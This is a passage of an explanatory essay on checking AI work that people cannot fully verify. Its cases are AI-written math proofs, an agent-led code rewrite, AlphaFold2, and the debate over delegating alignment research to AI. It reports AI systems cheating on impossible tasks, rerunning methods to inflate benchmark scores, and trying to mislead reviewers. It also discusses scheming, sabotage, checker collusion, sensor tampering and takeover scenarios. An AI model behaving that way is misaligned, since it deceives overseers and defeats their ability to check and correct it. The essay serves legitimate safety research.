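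About 42 per cent of the main results had a complete Lean proof, which leaves around 216 without one if each family has one main result. OpenAI warned that some unformalised results might contain errors, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

The warning was justified within a day, when a sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error broke the argument of one and a construction that the other two depended on. The blogger Zvi writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that none of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, in some cases only to clarify an assumption or correct a citation.

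People found problems in 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4 per cent) in the first few days, but few had read much of the collection by then. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that seven of them seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

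By late November, mathematicians had confirmed little of the collection. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of it to be right or fixable, but with some errors, possibly serious, among the results without Lean proofs. The boldest claims included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to some problems, and a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis. In October, International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that mathematicians had not confirmed these claims, and that major results usually need months or years of review.

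Even for the formalised results, Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The results that OpenAI announced in 2026 therefore leave quite different amounts to take on trust:

| OpenAI's claim | Has a proof checker accepted it? | What readers still had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ten results, August | Yes, all ten | That the formal statements say what the papers claim |
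| Navier–Stokes, September | Yes | The written argument where it differs from the Lean code |
| 372 families of results, October | About 42 per cent | The formal statements, and everything in the other 58 per cent |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, October | Yes | The formal statement, until outside experts have examined it |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, October | OpenAI had published neither a paper nor a formal proof | Everything |

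The last claim concerns another million-dollar problem, about the mathematical basis of particle physics. OpenAI gave its 1,147-page proof to five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. Until then, outsiders can only judge the company and the five physicists, much as a layman judges experts.

A reader who needs only one of the unformalised results could formalise it without waiting for OpenAI. For example, the GitHub user plby has published a Lean proof, *Erdos90*, of OpenAI's earlier counterexample to a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points.

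### Rewriting a large program in eleven days

Bun is a program that developers use to run software written in JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, reported in July 2026 that AI agents had translated 535,496 lines of its code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. A reviewer reading 400 lines an hour would need about 1,340 hours to read that much code once.

Bun already had a large set of tests, which did much of the checking that people would otherwise have done by reading the code. Most of them are JavaScript or TypeScript programs that run on the finished Bun, so they work whatever language Bun itself is written in. They were also written before the agents started, to record what Bun was supposed to do, so the agents' misunderstandings could not have shaped them. The tests served as the kind of answer key that Wei advises writing in advance.

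Developers can also check situations that no test covers by giving the same input to the old and new versions and investigating any difference. Someone writing a new program has no old version to compare it with, so translation is unusually well suited to delegation.

Tests like these can miss faults that appear only under heavy load, on an unusual computer or after days of running. They can also miss security holes, because ordinary users never do what an attacker would. Rust's compiler can catch some of what the tests miss, because it rejects many mistakes in handling memory that Zig's allows. But programmers can switch off some of its checks by marking code as "unsafe", and agents that follow the old Zig code closely may have to do so often. A faithful translation would also preserve any fault in the old version that no test caught.

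Sumner's account is the maker's own, and Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and sells AI agents for programming, benefits if people believe it. Passing the tests is good evidence that the new version does most of what the old one did, but weaker evidence about rare faults. To measure those, someone would have to compare the number of bugs users reported in the months after the switch with the usual number for the Zig version, leaving out bugs that both versions share.

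### Predicting the shapes of proteins

A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicts the shape from the protein's amino acid sequence. Nobody can check a prediction by following the calculation, so biologists rely on the system's track record. Ortmann argues that they are justified in doing so.

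The best part of that record comes from CASP, a contest to predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020, AlphaFold2's typical error in the backbone of a protein was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next-best team's was 2.8 ångströms. Contestants could not have memorised the answers, so this is a much better test than checking how well a system reproduces shapes that were public when its developers trained it.

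AlphaFold2's developers also trained it to give each part of a prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how closely that part would match a measured shape. Biologists usually treat scores above 90 as very reliable and those below 50 as a sign that the part may have no fixed shape. Users can therefore keep the high-scoring parts of a prediction and ignore the rest, which they could not do from a track record alone.

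But the confidence score can be high when the prediction is wrong or incomplete. In 2022, Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter tested AlphaFold2 on 98 proteins that switch between two stable shapes. In 94 per cent of its predictions, it gave one shape and missed the other. Its confidence scores were moderate or high for 74 per cent of the parts that change. A biologist who looked only at the score would have had no reason to suspect a second shape.

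The score also describes only each part's immediate surroundings. AlphaFold2 may predict both halves of a protein well but put them at the wrong angle to each other, and users have to check a separate measure of confidence in the angle. In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with laboratory measurements and found substantial errors in about a tenth of even the highest-confidence predictions. If the errors are independent, a chemist who relies on five such predictions has about a 59 per cent chance that all five are free of such errors.

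Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as hypotheses. For many uses this is enough, because a biologist who chooses an experiment based on a wrong prediction will usually discover the error from the experiment, after losing some weeks of work. A company that used the prediction to skip the experiment would be relying on the score for something neither the score nor the contest was designed to establish.

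### Comparing the checks

In each of these cases, people checked something narrower instead of reading the work. A proof checker can determine almost perfectly whether a proof follows the rules. Bun's tests show how the program behaves in the situations that the test writers thought of. AlphaFold2's score only estimates a prediction's accuracy, but it covers millions of proteins whose structures nobody has measured.

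Most of the known faults were just outside what the machine had checked. Appel and Haken's mistakes were in the part they did by hand, and OpenAI's sign error was in manuscripts without Lean proofs. The Navier–Stokes paper differed from the code the kernel had accepted. This suggests people with little time to read should spend it on the formal statement, the untested situations and the links between checked and unchecked parts.

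The clinic would struggle to copy any of this directly. It has no tests for its booking program, no formal statement of what "private" means, and no old program to compare with the new one. But it could do something similar on a small scale. Before asking for the program, the staff could write down thirty awkward situations from the paper diary, such as a first visit just before lunch or two brothers with the same initials, and what should happen in each.

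These cases also make this kind of reliance look safer than it is, because people are more likely to write about their successes. Suppose 100 companies have AI agents rewrite a large program, and 30 succeed. If half of the successful companies publish an account but one in twenty of the others does, about 81 per cent of the published accounts will describe a success. OpenAI has published 372 families of results from about 4,000 problems, and Sutherland wants it to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. Companies could make accounts like Sumner's far more informative by announcing such projects before they start, so that outsiders could count the failures too.

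## The dispute over relying on plans made by AI

A small program could check OpenAI's formal proofs, and Bun's developers could test the new version before they switched to it. Someone who receives a plan often has no comparable way to check it. Researchers who study the dangers of AI disagree about whether people could safely act on plans from AI systems that know more than they do.

### Why plans are hard to check

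A plan is good if carrying it out has good effects, some of which may take years to appear. People can run a program many times before they depend on it, but they may get only one chance to carry out a plan, as when a clinic merges with another practice.

Even one full trial of a plan reveals little about its quality when luck affects the outcome. Suppose a clinic thinks a plan is equally likely to be good, with a 90 per cent chance of success, or mediocre, with a 60 per cent chance. If the plan succeeds, the probability that it was a good one rises only from 50 to 60 per cent.

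The maker of a plan may also know things that whoever judges it does not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century. That person could study the whole design and still not understand why cold air would come out, because the cooling depends on physics that nobody knew at the time.

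Whether a plan is good for the person relying on it depends on the planner's goals as well as the planner's knowledge. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) cites a result that, under standard conditions, someone who would adopt an expert's probabilities as her own would also be willing to let him decide for her. But an expert who predicts everything correctly can still choose badly for a client if their goals differ.

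### Yudkowsky's argument and Christiano's reply

In 2022, Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. One concerns what he calls a pivotal act, an action drastic enough to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. He argues that if people already knew how to do this, they would not need an AI to plan it. The plan must therefore depend on something the AI has worked out and people have not, so people cannot use their own knowledge to predict all of the plan's results. Yudkowsky concludes that no AI output is both checkable by humans and powerful enough to make the world safe.

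People can sometimes check an answer they could not have found, which weakens this argument. Someone who could never factor a large number can still check proposed factors by multiplying them. People also take medicines whose effects they cannot fully trace, because someone has run a trial. Yudkowsky's claim is more plausible for plans that nobody can try out safely. He also thinks that a sufficiently aware AI system could behave well in order to deceive people, so its track record would be a poor guide too. If he is right about both, neither output-focused nor process-focused checking would work.

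Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calls the claim that people could not check such plans "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". In his experience, checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every area of research and development. Asked for examples, he said that a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one, and that testing a computer chip is much easier than building it.

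Christiano also expects AI systems to help with checking, because developers could train one system to raise compelling objections to another's proposals. Yudkowsky thinks highly intelligent systems might make a deal instead, with the checker approving a harmful plan for a share of the gains. Christiano replies that training can select for systems that compete well, and that early systems will be too messy to verify promises by examining one another's code. Trials of debate between AI systems give his proposal some support, though mostly on questions whose answers somebody already knew.

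Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree mainly about whether AI systems can greatly reduce the danger through work that people can check piece by piece. Yudkowsky expects AI systems' abilities to jump suddenly, so he looks for a single act that would be enough. Christiano expects gradual improvement, with AI systems contributing to safety research and demonstrating risks well before they could overpower people.

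Christiano agrees, however, that people have to get AI safety right on the first critical try, and that some of the highest-level questions will depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning rather than experiments. He also accepts that people could be unable to check some plans, even if they can check most research. He worries that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it, in ways they would not recognise even after studying its proposed actions for a very long time.

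A plan can also be much easier to check than to produce and still be too hard to check. If a plan would take 1,000 person-years to produce and 100 to check, a team of five would need 20 years to check it. People sometimes miss mistakes even in work they can read in full. Alfred Kempe made an honest mistake in his proof of the four-colour theorem, and mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years.

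### Clients who do not know what to ask for

Wentworth thinks that delegating to AI can fail even if the AI is honest and no cleverer than a human expert. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains at length that nobody can draw them, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks this is what usually happens when people delegate thinking they could not do themselves, and that at best the expert guesses what the client needs and ignores the rest of the request.

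In a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth imagines an AI system giving him a mathematical proof that a certain fridge is the best one for him by his long-term values. A proof checker could confirm every step, but Wentworth could not tell whether the proof makes the right assumptions about his values, because he doesn't understand them well enough. Similarly, if people are confused about what AI safety requires, they could not tell whether a plan for achieving it makes the right assumptions.

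A client can ask another expert to check the first one's work, but then she has to judge the second expert. Christiano described an extreme version of this, called HCH, in which a person divides a question among several AI systems, each of which divides its part among others, until the parts are small enough to answer immediately. Wentworth thinks this repeats the client's problem at every level. That depends on how the question divides. An interactive proof gets simpler with every round, but a research plan may require someone at every level to judge what matters, and this judgment may never get easier.

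Christiano and Wentworth therefore disagree about whether people can usually judge work they could not do themselves. People often can when the hard part is finding an answer, but when it is knowing which questions to ask, they have the same trouble judging the work as doing it.

Wentworth's critics point out that people delegate intellectual work all the time, and that most office jobs consist of doing such delegated work. This is good evidence that delegation is usually worthwhile, but a company can survive many bad reports. Christiano gave a better reply when discussing programs that may or may not halt. He said that the client can refuse work that is hard to judge.

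One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* noted that people debating AI safety, the closest thing to AI systems debating it, seldom agree. This is some evidence for Wentworth, since both sides know the subject well and still cannot settle which arguments are sound. The commenter expected Christiano to reply that much better debaters would do better. Wentworth still thinks there is a significant chance that people could successfully delegate most safety research to AI.

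### Starting with work that experiments can test

For Carlsmith, the answer depends on the kind of research. He divides research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, according to how people can evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | By a score | Making a model agree less often with users' false beliefs |
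| Normal science | By experiments and predictions, and sometimes formal methods | Finding out what a model's internal activity represents |
| Conceptual research | By thinking and arguing | Working out an overall strategy for building safe AI |

Carlsmith thinks that people have a good record of judging normal science, but a much weaker one in philosophy, futurism and politics, where disagreements last for generations. He would therefore start by giving AI systems research that experiments or formal methods can test. This could include much of the research on how to check AI systems' work, such as comparing forms of debate or studying how well a model's behaviour on easy tasks predicts its behaviour on hard ones. People could then use the results to judge AI systems' conceptual research.

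Carlsmith's immediate goal is an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, rather than one that far surpasses them. People already judge research at that level when it comes from colleagues. But they usually have good reason to think a colleague is trying to do good research, and they may not have good reason to think so of an AI system. Carlsmith treats "scheming", in which a system deceives people as part of a plan to gain power, as a separate problem. A scheming system could sabotage its research or hide how capable it is.

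The order that Carlsmith proposes is sensible, because it uses AI systems first where people are most likely to notice their mistakes. It still requires some of the harder kind of judgement. An experiment can show that a method of checking works on questions with known answers, but someone must decide whether it will also work on questions without them. Carlsmith accepts that deciding whether a system is safe enough involves combining different kinds of evidence, which is partly a conceptual task. He is cautiously optimistic that building his expert-level system won't require major conceptual advances that experiments can't test.

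### Mistakes without any intent to deceive

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI systems helps people decide whether the next is safe. They argue that people could end up confidently releasing a dangerous system even if none of the systems doing the research is scheming.

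Their main worry is about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. For example, researchers can't safely give a powerful AI system the chance to cause a disaster and watch what it does. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much the results reveal about the real danger. If people misjudge this in the same way every time, AI systems trained on their approval will learn to repeat the mistake. Similarly, the small models that Wen and colleagues trained on human approval learned to make wrong answers more convincing.

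AI systems may also make mistakes that human reviewers don't think to look for. In one example from Bowkis and colleagues, an AI system doing research names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.

Even correct research can mislead when people combine it. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50 per cent, and each paper reports a result that is twice as likely if the system is safe. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. But suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming system would be as likely as a safe one to produce all ten results. The chance of scheming is then still about 9 per cent. A thousand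 more papers relying on the same theory would not reduce it below 9 per cent.

In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes like these. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a substance called the aether. Experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity later changed their minds, and the delay did little harm. But if people wrongly conclude that a very capable AI system is safe, they may discover the mistake only after releasing the system, when they can no longer correct it.

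Christiano expects people to learn a lot from experiments before that point. Bowkis and colleagues agree that researchers can test their methods on weaker systems, but doubt that the results will hold for systems that surpass people. Their doubt seems fair, though they give little evidence of how large the problem is. They cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible programming tasks, but the testers caught this cheating, so the test does not measure how much goes unnoticed. They suggest a better measurement, in which one team has an AI system hide mistakes in a collection of papers and another team searches for them with AI help.

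### AI research scored by benchmarks

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested an AI system on research that people can score. They worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic and used the company's model Claude Opus 4.8 as the researcher. The model looked for ways to train small AI models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and agreeing with users' false beliefs.

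Five copies of Claude worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them out and shared the results. A separate program scored each trained model on several benchmarks, using

share of the gap closed = (score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improved from 40 to 70 out of 100 would have closed half the gap. The program combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. If a method closed 50 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 2 per cent on another, the ordinary average would be 26 per cent but the geometric mean would be 10 per cent.

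For all ten problems, the best method also improved the models' scores on a benchmark that the AI researchers did not know about. It usually helped in conversations where another AI system invented new situations to provoke the bad behaviour. The improvements are therefore probably not just ways of passing particular tests.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with at least a year's experience of AI safety research to propose methods for seven of the problems. The participants wrote 30 proposals, spending up to eight hours on each. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the AI systems a human idea to start from didn't help.

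Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the AI, because the people could not test and improve their ideas. The AI's result was also the best of about 150 attempts per problem, so luck inflates it. If 150 methods were equally good, random variation would make the top score about 2.6 standard errors too high on average. There were roughly four human ideas per problem, and the best of four equally good methods would score about 1 standard error too high on average.

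The check for harmful side effects was also weak. It rejected methods that clearly made a model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but it would miss a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points in scores for following instructions. Those scores fell for all ten of the winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for half of them. Anyone who read only that the methods had passed might not realise that the models had become worse at following instructions.

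A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the AI researcher reran the same method to get a higher score by chance, and in a few it tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals. None of the 39 became a winning method. The monitor was also an AI system, and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the suspected cases, so both may have missed some cheating.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. After about 60 hours, this version scored 65 per cent on an automated safety audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. This test is closer to the situation in dispute, but the two models were nearly equal in ability, and people had again decided in advance what the audit should check for.

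These results support Christiano's optimism about research that can be scored reliably, and Carlsmith's advice to begin there. They are much weaker evidence against Wentworth, because people had already chosen the problems and decided how to measure them, which he considers the hard part. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

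### AI research judged by people who know the question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI on research that has no set score to aim for. They found two teams of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public, and gave each team's question to Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, the AI had six days, $3,000 worth of AI use and money for computing. The researchers then reviewed the AI's papers as they would conference submissions. On a scale of 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

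Claude did almost all the engineering without help. It read the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. It was much worse at deciding what to do next. On one question, it planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. It spent less than half of its AI budget on either paper, although it recognised that neither met its target standard.

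The other paper was about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. Claude tried six signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that such signals offer no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". An AI reviewer had made the same objection before Claude submitted the paper.

AI reviewers identified many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, which supports part of Christiano's reply. But the reviewers mixed serious objections with minor ones, and Claude mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing its approach. Wentworth would presumably say that Claude received the criticism without knowing which parts mattered. Kirgis and colleagues add that they cannot tell how good the AI reviewers' judgement was, because both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejected everything would have been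 right about both.

The reviewers found no sign that Claude had misrepresented its results to make the papers more impressive. Its mistakes were therefore the honest kind that Bowkis and colleagues describe, but these reviewers noticed them. They had spent months on the same questions, so the test does not show whether someone who could not have done the research would also have noticed the mistakes.

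Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They plan further tests with newer models, which may well do better.

Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference between models cannot explain why it did well in one and badly in the other. The studies differed in many other ways, but the most obvious explanation is that Claude could learn from a score after every attempt in the study where it did well, and had to judge its own progress in the other. If that is right, AI systems will take longer to produce reliable plans in areas where nobody can score the plans.

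Neither study directly tests whether people can judge work they could not do. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing this with research that specialists can judge but others find difficult. Researchers could give non-specialists a mixture of sound and flawed plans, with and without AI critics, and compare their verdicts with the specialists'. Wentworth's position would be much weaker if the non-specialists did nearly as well, while Christiano's would be much weaker if they accepted many of the flawed plans even with the critics' help.

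### A reversible plan, a testable plan and an irreversible plan

Suppose an AI system recommends a new weekly timetable to the clinic, and the staff think it is as likely to waste ten hours of their time a month as to save ten. Committing to it for a year would save them nothing on average, but trying it for a month and keeping it only if it helps would save an average of 55 hours over the year. It therefore makes sense to try the plan even if they cannot judge it in advance. Wentworth's warning still applies to what they measure, because the timetable might save staff time only because elderly patients have given up trying to book. The clinic can undo that harm only if someone notices it.

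More is at stake if an AI system plans how to move the clinic's patient records overnight, but the clinic can rehearse the plan on a copy of the records. Staff can count the records afterwards and open those of patients with unusual histories. They can also ask a second AI system how the plan might go wrong and have an engineer test each possibility on the copy. Christiano's proposal works well here because the engineer can settle each objection by experiment, so nobody has to decide which AI system is more persuasive. A rehearsal may still miss problems that arise only with the live system.

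These researchers worry most about a plan for releasing an AI system so capable that people could not switch it off if it turned against them. A company cannot fully rehearse such a release, because the system might behave well until it had a real opportunity to take control. The company could test weaker systems and have each generation help assess the next, as in the plan Bowkis and colleagues consider. But if each of ten assessments had an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were right would be only about 60 per cent.

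The company would also need to be far more confident than the clinic. By Bańka and Chudziak's rule, if a disaster would be 1,000 times as bad as a success would be good, the company should go ahead only if it is at least 99.9 per cent sure the system is safe. The ten papers with a shared theory would leave it about 91 per cent sure. More papers of the same kind would not help, so the company would need evidence that does not depend on that theory.

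If the company can't get such evidence, it can wait, or make each new system only slightly more capable than the last, so that experience with one is a better guide to the next. Waiting is difficult if competitors don't also wait, which is why Carlsmith thinks restraint in developing more capable systems remains extremely important even if AI can do much of the safety research. Christiano, the most optimistic of these researchers about checking, wrote in 2022 that no existing plan for aligning AI was particularly likely to work without a lot of trial and revision.
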